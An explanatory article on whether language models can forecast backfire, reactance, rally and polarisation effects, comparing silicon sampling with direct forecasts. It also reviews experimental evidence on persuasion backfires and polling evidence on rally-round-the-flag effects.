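# Can AI models predict backfire, rally and polarisation effects in public opinion?

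## Backfire, reactance, rallies and polarisation, and how models forecast them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can forecast how people will react to a message, policy or crisis. A user describes the event and the audience, and the model predicts the response far faster and more cheaply than a survey could measure it. Steve Bickley, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, wrote in 2026 that people in polling, market research and public consultation increasingly discuss using models this way, for example to pretest vaccination messages.

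Suppose a health ministry drafts a stern message during an epidemic, telling people to get vaccinated or answer for the deaths they cause. Officials ask a model how the public will react, and it predicts that support for vaccination will rise. That is a sensible prediction for messages in general, since outright backfire is uncommon, but the officials hardly needed a model to make it. They want to know whether this message is an exception, and whether it will harden the attitudes of people who already distrust the ministry. A model that predicts a rise for every message cannot help them answer either question, even if it is usually right.

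### Four reactions

The quantity to forecast is the *treatment effect*, the difference in average response between people randomly assigned to receive a message (or a description of an event) and people who did not receive it. Random assignment matters because opinion also changes without any message. Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccination policy reactance*, asked Germans at four points in 2020 whether COVID-19 vaccination should be compulsory. About 73% favoured it in April, under lockdown, and 41% at the end of October. If a ministry had launched a stern campaign in May and compared its polls before and after, it would have seen support fall sharply and might well have blamed the campaign. A randomised experiment avoids this mistake because both groups live through the same events and only one receives the message.

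A message *backfires* when its treatment effect runs opposite to the intended one, on average or within some group. If the stern message takes support for vaccination from 60 to 55 on a 100-point scale, it has backfired. If it was meant to add ten points and adds only one, it has not. Psychologists also speak of a "boomerang effect", and *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, a study of messages against the Islamic State, gives the example of people who come to like a behaviour more because someone has forbidden it. The word backfire describes an outcome, whatever its cause. Readers may have misunderstood the message, disliked the messenger, or inferred from the message that many other people were refusing vaccination.

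One possible cause is *reactance*, the urge to resist, or to do the opposite, when a message seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. *When Visual Communication Backfires*, a 2025 paper on climate appeals in Switzerland, describes it as part of a causal chain. The chain begins when something, often an attempt at persuasion, threatens a freedom that people believe they have. The threat makes them feel an angry, unpleasant motivation, and they try to regain the freedom by arguing with the message, disparaging its source or doing what was forbidden.

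Sprengholz and colleagues measured the anger directly by asking 993 Germans in June 2020 to imagine that COVID-19 vaccination would be either voluntary or compulsory, and then to rate how frustrated, annoyed, disturbed and restricted they felt. Anger averaged 3.44 on a seven-point scale under the compulsory policy and 2.54 under the voluntary one. Angrier participants were also less willing to have a flu jab, although the imagined policy did not cover it.

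This kind of anger does not always lead to backfire. *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) compared a forceful, shaming message about keeping distance with a supportive one that stressed choice and with no message, among 25,718 people in 89 countries. People who read the forceful message felt more defiant than those who read the supportive one (2.79 against 2.54 on average), but no more defiant than those who read nothing. Intentions to keep distance did not meaningfully differ between the forceful message and either alternative. These results give a ministry a reason to prefer a supportive message to a forceful one, but no evidence that a forceful message changes what people plan to do compared with sending none. The experiment ran from April to September 2020, when everyone had been hearing such appeals for weeks or months, so the group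 given no message had still been exposed to earlier ones.

A *rally effect* is a rise in support for a national leader after a war, an attack or another crisis. For example, approval of George W. Bush soared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A rally can surprise forecasters who expect bad news to hurt whoever is in charge, but it does not reverse an intended effect, because nobody designed the event to persuade. Researchers cannot randomly assign wars, so much of the evidence on rallies comes from polls taken before and after, which have the weakness that the German figures illustrate.

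*Polarisation backlash* occurs when a message or event moves one group towards a position and another away from it. Political endorsements are a familiar trigger. In *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies*, Flores, Rubaltelli and colleagues (2022) studied 12,955 people in seven countries and found that cues from political elites polarised attitudes to pandemic policy. According to the University of Colorado Boulder, each participant judged one of two plans modelled on real proposals, either a stricter one meant to keep case numbers down or one that put economic recovery first.

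The imagined vaccine mandate in Germany also polarised people. Sprengholz and colleagues estimated that, among people who disliked mandates, the anger it provoked lowered willingness to have a flu jab by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale. Explaining why high vaccination rates matter reduced that loss to 0.70 points. Among people who liked mandates, the voluntary policy provoked more anger, and the mandate raised willingness by an estimated 0.29 points. These figures cover only the mandate's effect through reactance. The researchers randomised the policy but not the anger, so the estimates assume that anger causes the reluctance, though some third trait could produce both.

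Movements like these can cancel out. If half the country moves up six points and the other half moves down six, the average treatment effect is zero. A forecast of "no change" would be correct about the average but would miss the shift in both halves.

### Two ways to get a forecast from a model

A model can forecast an effect by playing the respondents one at a time, or by stating the answer outright.

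The first method, *silicon sampling*, uses a language model to answer survey questions as if it were many different respondents. For each respondent, researchers give the model a *persona*, a description of the person it must answer as. A persona may be a line of demographics, such as a 67-year-old retired nurse from Leipzig who votes Green, or it may be far more detailed. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes "digital twins", for which researchers put one real person's earlier survey answers and interview transcripts in the prompt.

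For the ministry's message, a run might go as follows. All the numbers are invented.

1. The researcher draws 1,000 personas from a representative survey, half of whom trust the ministry and half of whom do not.
2. For each persona the researcher sends the model two separate prompts. One contains the persona and a question: how much do you support the vaccination programme, from 0 to 100? The other places the stern message between the persona and the question.
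3. The model returns a number each time. The retired nurse, who trusts the ministry, gives 82 without the message and 86 with it.
4. The researcher averages the answers in each condition and subtracts. The average is 60 without the message and 64 with it, so the forecast is a rise of four points.
5. The researcher repeats the subtraction within each group, to see whether the message divides people.

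Now suppose that the ministry also pays for a real experiment with the same message and question.

| | Simulated, no message | Simulated, message | Simulated effect | Real, no message | Real, message | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the ministry | 80 | 85 | +5 | 78 | 84 | +6 |
| Distrust the ministry | 40 | 43 | +3 | 42 | 36 | −6 |
| Everyone | 60 | 64 | +4 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The simulation missed a backfire among the distrustful half of the country and the polarisation that came with it. Checking only the no-message columns would not reveal this error, because there the simulation comes within two points for each group and matches the national average exactly.

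The method's name comes from *Out of One, Many*, in which Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave the model GPT-3 first-person backstories built from thousands of real participants in American surveys, partly because internet text doesn't represent the electorate fairly. They compared the simulated and human samples only on existing opinions, looking at the words used to describe each party's supporters, how people voted, and how their attitudes and traits were related.

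Responses to persona prompts are easy to over-interpret. Madden (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* that a model told to be a Midwestern farmer imitates what such a person might say, based on its training text, rather than sampling a farmer from a population. This imitation may be good enough when people have written a great deal about how a group reacts.

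In a *direct forecast*, the researcher asks the model, without using personas, how many points the message will change support by, both overall and among people who distrust the ministry. The model might predict a two-point rise overall and a three-point fall among the distrustful. This takes one prompt instead of 2,000. The model can also draw openly on whatever it has learned about earlier experiments, including research on reactance, which a simulated retired nurse would have no reason to mention.

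The same model can predict the direction of an effect much better when asked directly than when it simulates participants. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested models both ways on a benchmark of 30 social experiments based on classic human studies. On a net score for getting the direction of effects right, the best model reached 0.847 when it judged the direction outright and 0.453 when the researchers computed the effect from its simulated participants. Two things limit how far this gap applies to the ministry's case. First, the simulated participants acted on what they observed and affected one another, so errors could build up more than they would in a single survey question, and results were worse for longer causal chains. Second, the models' training data very likely included accounts of classic experiments, which probably raised the scores for direct judgments more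 than those for simulations.

### Matching opinions and matching changes

The invented table illustrates a distinction that most of the later evidence depends on, between matching what people think now and matching how they change when something happens to them. A forecast that does the first may not do the second. A simulation that puts everyone ten points too high in both conditions describes the public badly but still gets the effect exactly right, because the error cancels when one condition is subtracted from the other.

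Some of the better-known successes of silicon sampling are in describing existing opinion. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that adding a country label to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages in the European Social Survey from −0.03 to 0.52. This is a large improvement in estimating where Danes and Bulgarians stand, but it doesn't show whether a model can predict how either would react to a scolding message from their health ministry.

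*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether simulated survey answers matched both people's real answers and the real treatment effects. It used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate messages or exercises, or none. Three language models answered as each participant. On a 100-point scale, their answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, similar to two standard regression models (23 to 24). But their estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error of a little over 4. Across countries, accuracy on answers barely correlated with accuracy on treatment effects (0.10).

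Li and Ji then picked, as a careful practitioner would, the prompt whose answers came closest to those of real people in the untreated group. That prompt, which showed the model examples from similar respondents, made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. The regressions were fitted to human data, so the comparison with them is not quite even. The three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) are also small ones from 2024 and 2025, and the systems of late 2026 may well make smaller errors. Neither point justifies choosing a simulation by how closely its answers match those of real people.

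GPT-4o-mini overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs about climate change. Among the human participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and climate-friendly action was only 0.11. In the model's simulated answers it ranged from 0.39 to 0.75, depending on the prompt. When Li and Ji rewrote some of the messages to push the opposite way, the predicted attitudes generally shifted to match, but the predicted actions showed no consistent pattern. If a model's forecast of behaviour hardly depends on which way a message pushes, it is unlikely to distinguish messages that work from those that backfire.

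A simulation can match people's individual answers and still get the direction of an effect wrong, as a small constructed example from Zheng and colleagues shows. Two players each pick 0 or 1 at random, then pick again. The first always repeats their earlier choice. The second does the same unless the experimenter reveals the first player's choice, in which case a human copies it and a simulated player picks the opposite. Every player, human or simulated, picks 1 half the time in every round and condition, so a check on individual answers would find no error. But revealing the choice raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 100% among humans and lowers it from 50% to 0% in the simulation.

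Simulated people may also change their minds differently from real people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared models with matched human participants reading debates, and found that the models tended to revise their beliefs more often and in smaller steps. This pattern is a poor match for people who hold firm when their views are challenged.

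Silicon sampling can miss minority responses entirely. The standard method treats each call to the model as one draw from the range of answers that people matching the persona would give. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are. One model correctly described a distribution as 70% one answer and 30% the other, but when asked 200 times for a single draw, it gave the first answer every time. If the 30% had been people angered by a stern message, the simulated public would have included none of them, even though the model could describe them when asked. This is a reason to expect direct forecasts to catch some backfires that silicon samples miss.

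### Training cutoffs and leaked results

A model's training data ends at some date, the *training cutoff*, and may include any result made public before then, whether in a journal article, a press release or a social media post. Suppose that another country tested the ministry's message in 2023 and announced that it had backfired. A model with a 2025 cutoff that now predicts a backfire may be recalling the announcement, in which case its success would be no evidence that it can predict the effect of an untested message. Hullman and colleagues list this kind of memorisation among the risks of using simulated participants in place of people. It probably matters more for backfires than for ordinary effects, because surprising results attract more coverage.

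The cleanest safeguard against memorisation is to test a model on results that had not been released by its training cutoff. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) reports such a test on part of an archive of 70 American survey experiments. GPT-4's predictions still correlated strongly with the real effects in studies that had been neither published nor posted online by the cutoff, so memory alone does not explain its accuracy on effects in general. This doesn't show that GPT-4 can predict backfires, which are rare, because a model could miss most of them and still achieve a high correlation across hundreds of effects.

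Researchers can also check for memorisation by comparing models with different training cutoffs. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, a 2026 study, used four models with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025 and tested whether the later ones made smaller errors, as memorisation would imply. Four models allow a rough check at best, so the researchers also ran the same prompts through versions such as Claude 3 Haiku, whose training data ended in August 2023, before the survey results came out, and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose data ran to July 2025. None of these precautions works if the model can search the web during the test, so testers then have to switch the search off or ask about something that has not happened yet.

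## How often persuasion backfires in experiments on people

To judge a model's forecasts of backfire, we need to know roughly how often persuasion moves people in the opposite direction from the one intended. Political scientists have changed their minds about this since 2010. For several years many of them, and even more journalists, believed that correcting people on a political topic tended to strengthen their mistaken beliefs. The evidence now suggests that this seldom happens.

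### The experiments that made backfire famous

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, trace the idea that persuasion can backfire to a 1944 book that described "boomerangs" among people who resented what they read or heard. In 1979 the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper showed students mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime. Supporters of the penalty reported becoming more supportive, and opponents more opposed.

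The name "backfire effect" caught on after *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) tested corrections inside a news story, where people usually meet them. Students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock article in which a politician made a misleading claim. Some students, chosen at random, also read a passage correcting it. Everyone then rated how far they agreed with the claim, on a five-point scale.

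In the first experiment, in autumn 2005, 130 students read an article quoting George W. Bush defending the Iraq war and implying that Saddam Hussein had possessed weapons of mass destruction. The correction described the Duelfer Report, which documented that Iraq had neither stockpiles nor an active weapons programme before the invasion. Conservatives who read the correction were twice as likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons as conservatives who did not. In spring 2006 the researchers tested three more corrections on 197 students.

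| Claim corrected | Group expected to resist | Result in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (2005) | Conservatives | Backfire: 32% agreed without the correction, 64% with it |
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (2006) | Conservatives | The correction worked |
| Bush's tax cuts raised government revenue | Conservatives | Backfire: 36% agreed without the correction, 67% with it |
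| Bush banned stem cell research | Liberals | No significant effect |

A further test, on a claim from Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, produced no notable effect, so backfires occurred in two of the five experiments.

Nyhan and Reifler suspected that people mentally argue against unwelcome facts and can end up with more reasons for their original view than they started with. Distrust of the media seemed a poor explanation, because a reader who distrusts a correction should ignore it rather than move the other way. In 2006 they also randomly labelled the articles as coming from the *New York Times* or Fox News, which made no detectable difference. The labels may have been too subtle for readers to notice.

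The two Iraq results are hard to reconcile. The researchers suggested that by 2006 the Bush administration had stopped relying on the weapons argument and conservatives cared less about the war. The researchers had also simplified the question. They then looked at students who called Iraq the country's most important problem. Only eight of these were right of centre, and the correction had no significant effect on them in either direction.

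The 2005 result also rests on very few people. The study included only 33 conservatives, so if about half of them read the correction, a gap of 32 percentage points is a difference of roughly five students. The margin of error on a gap between two groups that small is about 33 points either way. The published analysis did reach statistical significance, using the full five-point scale and all 130 students. The tax-cut result is more reliable, with 60 conservatives, but it covers one question at one university.

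### Larger experiments find almost none

The largest attempt to replicate the effect was *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019). In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues. They chose polarised issues, where backfire should be most likely, but none of the corrections backfired. According to Guess and Coppock, an earlier version of the work covered 36 issues and found one backfire. Even if all 36 corrections had no effect, about one would show a statistically significant backfire by chance at the usual threshold.

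People's politics still affected how much corrections changed their beliefs. Wood and Porter told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that people were especially happy to accept a correction when it contradicted the other side. A model could therefore correctly predict that one party will respond more than the other, but wrongly predict that the correction will backfire.

Guess and Coppock looked for backfire in attitudes as well as in factual beliefs. For one of their three experiments, they recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, days after a mass shooting in Orlando and amid fierce debate about gun control. Participants saw graphs from an invented academic article showing either that gun control reduces deaths and assaults or that it increases them. A third group saw no evidence. On an index of support for gun control, the group shown no evidence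 averaged −0.03, the group shown favourable evidence 0.06, and the group shown unfavourable evidence 0.00.

That last group ended up 0.03 more supportive than people who saw nothing, a nominal backfire that could easily be due to chance because each average had a standard error of 0.04. Guess and Coppock also examined supporters and opponents of gun control separately and found no backfire in this experiment or the other two.

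If average opinion moves against a message, at least some people backfired. An average shift in the intended direction doesn't rule out backfire, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message. If 80 people in 100 move up two points and 20 move down three, the average still rises by one point. A wider spread of answers in the treated group would be a warning sign of such hidden backfire, but in the gun-control experiment the spread was about the same in all three groups.

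Other teams had similar results. *Processing political misinformation* reports two experiments correcting political claims associated with Donald Trump. In both, belief in the false claims stayed below its starting level after the explanation. *Does the “backfire effect” exist*, a review of seven major studies by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found some backfire in the two early studies (2010 and 2012) and none in the five later ones (2015 to 2019). It notes that the early cases involved especially contentious topics or ambiguous claims.

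### How false backfires arise

Small samples are the simplest cause of apparent backfire. Suppose a message truly raises support by three points on a 100-point scale, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. An experiment with 50 people in each group will show a fall in support about 27% of the time because of chance differences between the groups. With 1,000 people in each group, that happens less than once in 200 experiments. In the smaller experiment, an effect must be about ten points or more to be statistically significant, so any significant backfire will be greatly exaggerated.

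Testing many subgroups makes a false finding of backfire more likely. A researcher who finds no overall backfire can then check conservatives, then older people, then conservatives who follow politics closely. If a message has no effect in any of 20 separate groups, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant result in the wrong direction.

The published record looks rather like the product of such a search. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reviewed the cases in which a correction had supposedly backfired because it threatened people's worldview. It found that almost all the reported backfires occurred in subgroups, and that the subgroups kept changing. A real psychological tendency ought to turn up in the same sort of person more than once, but one study found backfire among politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin,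 another among Republicans with a strong interest in politics, and another among people worried about vaccine side effects.

Unreliable questions are a third cause. People often give different answers when asked the same question twice, especially about things they have never thought much about. Suppose someone's real belief in a claim is 3 out of 10, but they happen to answer 1 the first time. A correction then lowers their real belief to 2, and they answer 2 the second time. Their recorded belief has gone up even though the correction worked. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually low answers to be followed by higher ones and unusually high answers by lower ones.

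Swire-Thompson and her co-authors reasoned that a single question is usually less reliable than an average of several, and so should yield more false backfires. Their review covered 72 measures from 31 studies. Researchers had reported backfire on 37% of the single-question measures and on 8% of those that combined several questions. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reliability, since studies that ask more questions may also be better designed in other ways.

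Two later experiments tested the idea directly. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, asked people to rate 21 false claims from 0 to 10, then again three weeks later. Only one of two groups read a correction after each first rating. The claims ranged from the causes of the gender pay gap to whether Marmite, a salty British yeast spread, contains mainly meat.

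In the first experiment, with 388 people, belief in the average claim rose by two or more points among 12.65% of those who read the correction and 24.03% of those who read none. Belief rose without a correction partly because seeing a claim again makes it feel familiar and therefore true. Without the comparison group, a researcher might have reported that corrections backfired for one person in eight, when they roughly halved the number of people who moved the wrong way. The first experiment did not assign people to the two groups at random, but a second experiment that did, with 532 people, also found no claim that backfired more often with a correction than without one.

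Apparent backfires were much more common on claims with less reliable answers, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 between reliability and backfire in the two experiments. The importance people gave a claim made no detectable difference, and neither experiment found more backfire on claims that people had believed strongly at the start. These results fit poorly with the theory that people backfire to defend beliefs that matter to them, but 21 claims are few for this kind of test, and they may not have involved anyone's deepest convictions.

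The Marmite claim shows how easily a study can report a false backfire effect. In the second experiment, people who had read the correction believed the claim significantly more three weeks later than the comparison group had at first (*p* = 0.022). The difference was no longer significant once Swire-Thompson and colleagues adjusted for testing 21 claims.

Regression to the mean cannot explain every reported backfire. Nyhan and Reifler measured each student's belief only once and compared randomly assigned groups, so an unreliable question would have made their estimates noisier but would not have biased them towards backfire. The more plausible weaknesses of their study are the small number of students and splitting them by ideology.

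### Why false beliefs last, and why groups move together

Nyhan now rejects the popular reading of his work. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) describes the effect as "extremely rare in practice" and offers several other explanations for why so many false beliefs survive correction. The effects of corrections fade, while politicians and friendly media keep repeating the false claim. Corrections also rarely reach the people who saw the claim. Before the 2016 American election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

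His best example is Barack Obama's birth certificate. After Obama released the long form in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level. The message had worked and its effect had then faded, but a pollster who compared spring 2011 with spring 2012 would have seen a fall and might have called it a backfire. Forecasting that an effect will fade is different from forecasting a backfire.

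The political scientist Alexander Coppock has gone furthest in arguing that people respond to information in similar ways. In his doctoral dissertation, Coppock (2016) reported 20 survey experiments in which people's opinions moved slightly in the direction of the message, whatever their background or starting opinion. In most cases the change lasted at least ten days. In his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), he argues that partisans on both sides update their views in the same direction and by roughly the same amount.

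"Parallel" here means that both sides move in the same direction by about the same amount. Suppose that 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, and a persuasive article raises support to 74% and 34%. Both parties have moved four points, but they are still 40 points apart, so someone who looks only at the gap may conclude that neither side listens to evidence. Opinion can therefore look permanently polarised without any backlash, because the two sides may have started with different views and heard different things since.

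Coppock's claim covers information and arguments but not party cues, which are messages that reveal which side a politician or party is on. These cues can push supporters and opponents in opposite directions. Guess and Coppock make the same distinction. However, many real messages contain both an argument and a cue. A minister who explains a vaccine's benefits on television gives some viewers evidence and others a reason to be suspicious.

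Recent work on climate messages mostly fits the parallel pattern. It comes from megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments on the same outcome. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), for example, reports one conducted in 63 countries. For *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026), Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the strategies shifted several attitudes by one to four percentage points. The effects differed little between the parties, even though several of the theories behind these strategies predict that a message aimed at one group will work differently on another.

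None of the ten messages increased donations to environmental causes. A forecaster who correctly predicted the changes in attitudes, but expected donations to rise with concern, would have been wrong about donations for all ten. Much of the evidence against backfire is about what people believe or say they support, and the evidence about what they do is weaker.

### Where people do move the wrong way

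Reactance is the best-developed reason to expect real backfires. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966, but reactance has been hard to measure since then because it is a motivation and can't be observed directly. In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed treating it as a blend of anger and hostile thoughts. Participants read a message and rate how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated it made them feel. They also list the thoughts they had while reading, and coders count those that argue against the message. Participants answer separate questions about whether the message seemed to threaten their freedom to choose.

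A high score means only that a message may backfire. People can feel more defiant without changing their plans, as they did in the 89-country experiment on social distancing, so researchers still have to measure the outcome.

*Evaluating source credibility effects in health labelling using vending machines* describes a rare case involving real purchases, at a hospital in Britain. The labels were meant to discourage people from buying certain products, but one attributed to a highly credible source increased sales. The researchers suggest reactance as one of three explanations, since people in the emergency department may have waited for hours and not wanted dietary advice from the health service. But the increase appeared only at the emergency department's machine and only in card payments, and results this narrow often fail to replicate.

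The tone of an argument may matter more than its content. Most backfire experiments use polite, factual corrections on topics the researchers chose, and participants may not care deeply about any of them. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) used the language model GPT-3 to tailor counter-arguments to each participant, so that the message could target something the person cared about. The political scientist Wippell sums up the findings in *What Drives Polarization* by saying that how people argue matters as well as what they argue about. Hostile counter-arguments are the obvious danger, because an insult gives the listener a reason to resist that has nothing to do with the evidence, and an experiment that uses only polite fact-checks cannot detect this effect.

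Some of the most persistent claims of backfire concern vaccination, and the evidence for them is mixed. Guess and Coppock cite a 2014 experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which correcting a vaccine myth lowered the intention to vaccinate among people already averse to vaccines, and a 2015 experiment that found the effect again. But according to the 2020 review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, another researcher repeated the 2015 study with identical methods in 2017 and did not find the effect.

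A leaflet listing "myths and facts" might also backfire by making the myths more familiar, so that people later remember them as true. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports an attempt to reproduce one such result. The researchers asked several questions per topic instead of one, measured people before and after the correction, and tested them again a week later. They found no backfire. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* describes a similar history for claims that people had never met before. A small backfire appeared in the first experiment, but the experiments as a whole gave little support to the idea. The question was still open in August 2025, when another team published *Different vaccination debunking interventions*, a randomised trial designed to estimate both the benefits and the backfires of vaccine corrections.

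Other recent reversals are small. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* found that short videos teaching people to spot manipulation made viewers somewhat worse at judging honest content and more willing to share certain manipulative posts. Only the increase in sharing is a clear backfire, and the researchers describe such effects as typically small and dependent on context. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication of a well-known climate appeal, found some signs that the appeal lowered left-wing participants' intentions to act. This is the opposite of the usual prediction that the right will resist, and the researchers list measurement error as a possible cause.

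### A range for real backfires

No one has drawn a random sample of all the messages that governments, campaigns and companies send, so any overall rate of backfire is a judgement. The firmest evidence concerns factual corrections. Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues and found no backfire. If those issues were a fair sample and the experiments would have detected any backfire, a true rate above about 6% would have given them at least a 95% chance of finding a case. The review's figure of 8% for measures that combine several questions is a rough guide to backfire in subgroups, where most of the reported cases occur. That figure comes from studies in which researchers were looking for backfire, and it probably includes some false positives, but the studies may also have missed very small reversals.

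A cautious estimate is therefore that 0 to 5% of ordinary informative messages backfire on average across their audience, and that up to about 10% backfire within some identifiable group. These figures do not cover insults, threats, orders or party endorsements, which researchers have tested much less systematically and which probably backfire more often.

Backfire is rare, but the conditions that make it more likely are less certain. The importance of the topic, long the leading explanation, did not predict backfire across the 21 claims. More plausible causes are pressure on people's freedom to choose, hostility towards the audience, and a source that the audience regards as an opponent. Backfire also seems more likely for intentions and behaviour than for factual beliefs, because a person can accept a correction and still resent being told what to do. The ministry's stern message from the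 previous section has nearly all of these features, since it blames its readers, presses them to act and comes from an institution that half of them distrust. Its risk of backfiring is probably above the range for ordinary messages, but the existing experiments can't show by how much.

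## When publics rally behind a leader, and when they do not

Experiments give at least a rough idea of how often messages backfire, but to study rallies, researchers have to rely on polls from before and after real crises, most of them American. A few very large rallies dominate this evidence, and they are a poor guide to what usually happens.

### The polling record

The political scientist John Mueller gave the first systematic account of the rally effect in the early 1970s. *Anatomy of a Rally Effect* (Hetherington and Nelson, 2003) summarises his criteria for an event that produces a rally. It must be international, involve the United States and particularly the president, and be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused". Mueller's examples included military interventions, summits and the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. He found that approval of the president tended to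 rise after both good and bad news.

George H. W. Bush's rally in January 1991 is one of the clearest examples. Gallup found that 64% of Americans approved of his performance in the week before the Gulf War began and 82% right after. His approval reached 89% in March, after the victory, then fell below 60% by October as attention moved to the economy.

The rally behind his son, George W. Bush, was larger and lasted longer. His approval was 51% on 10 September 2001, 86% on 15 September and 90% a week later. In November 2002 it was still 68%. Hetherington and Nelson break the rise down by party, comparing a poll from the month before the attacks with one from 21 September. Approval rose from 89% to 98% among Republicans, from 53% to 91% among independents and from 28% to 84% among Democrats. Republican approval had little room to rise, so almost all of the rally came from people who had not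 supported Bush.

Moore's *Bush Job Approval Reflects Record "Rally" Effect*, published in the week after the September 11 attacks, lists the only 16 rises of ten points or more in presidential approval that Gallup had recorded since 1941. Seven followed hopes of peace rather than threats, including a 14-point rise for Lyndon Johnson when he halted the bombing of North Vietnam. Two came during domestic events, Bill Clinton's sex scandal and impeachment.

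Crises are far more common than that list suggests, and most of them barely move opinion. Murray (2017), in *The "Rally-'Round-the-Flag" Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, reviews how the estimates shrank. Early studies put the typical rally at five to seven points, but their authors had picked well-known crises. Later researchers used lists of events that other people had compiled for other purposes, which made it harder to favour the memorable ones:

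| Events | Average change in approval |
|---|---|
| Major US deployments without combat, 1950–1984 | 0 points (2 to 3 for well-publicised ones) |
| 41 international crises, 1950–1985 | +1.4 points |
| Militarised disputes during a crisis, but not during an ongoing war, 1933–1992 | +3.5 points |

Full-scale wars, which made up just 2% of the disputes in the last of these studies, were the exception and consistently produced sizeable rallies. Even this finding may overstate how consistently wars produce them. Morris (2026), in *I graphed every president's approval rating during "rally around the flag" events*, found clear double-digit rises in net approval (the share who approve minus the share who disapprove) in only three conflicts, the Second World War, the Gulf War and the Iraq war. Using net approval also makes rallies look bigger. If ten people in every hundred switch from disapproving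 to approving, approval rises by 10 points but net approval rises by 20.

Outside the United States, the average effect may be negative. Seo and Horiuchi (2022), in *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, used 34,118 survey responses to study 46 militarised disputes in 27 countries. On average, the disputes lowered approval of national leaders. Such disputes range widely in seriousness, so large rallies may still follow the most serious ones.

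### Wartime polls in Russia

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 appears to have produced a large rally in both countries. Volodymyr Zelenskyy's approval rose from about 30% to 90%, and Vladimir Putin's rose from 69% in January to 83% in March.

The Russian figures may not reflect what people really thought. In early March 2022 Russia made it a crime to "discredit" the armed forces, and people may not have felt safe telling a stranger on the phone what they thought of the president. Some critics of the war probably refused to answer surveys, and others may have given the answer they thought the state wanted.

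The invasion probably changed how honestly people answered polls. Constant dishonesty would matter less, because it would mostly cancel out when one poll is subtracted from another. Suppose, as a made-up example, that true approval rose from 65% to 70%, while the share of opponents who claimed to approve rose from 10% to 30%. Polls would then show approval rising from 68.5% to 79%, a gain of 10.5 points when the true gain was five.

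Researchers can reduce this problem with a *list experiment*. They show half of the respondents, chosen at random, a list of three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list plus a statement of support for Putin. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 70% of people agree with the extra statement, and no individual has had to reveal their view of it. But the estimates are imprecise, and a list experiment run only after the invasion cannot measure how much support changed. The rise in Putin's ratings is good evidence that more Russians were willing to express support, but weaker evidence of how many more actually supported him.

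### Patriotism and opinion leadership

Rallies have two main explanations. According to the *patriotism* explanation, an outside threat makes people think of themselves as members of the nation first and supporters of a party second. An American president is head of state as well as head of government, so people who feel more attached to the country also warm to its president. If this explanation is right, a rally should be larger when the country feels more threatened, approval should rise most among the president's opponents because it starts lowest there, and the rally should fade as the danger recedes.

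It also predicts that other national institutions will benefit. In March 2001, 30% of Americans said they trusted the government to do what was right always or most of the time. Two weeks after the September attacks, 64% did. But when ABC News asked about trust in January 2002, 69% expressed it if the question mentioned national security and the war on terrorism, and only 38% if it mentioned matters such as the economy and health care. Many people seem to have been judging the government by a different task rather than trusting it more in general.

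The political scientist Richard Brody developed the *opinion leadership* explanation, in which rallies depend on how opposition leaders respond to a crisis. At first, the president controls most of the information. Opposition leaders don't yet know the facts, so they keep quiet or offer vague support. Journalists normally report what both sides say, so they have little criticism to print. Opposition voters don't hear their party's usual attacks on the president, and some conclude that the president is doing well. On this account, these voters will rally behind the president only if their leaders hold back, and the rally will last about as long as that restraint. If the leaders attack from the start, there will be no rally and approval may fall.

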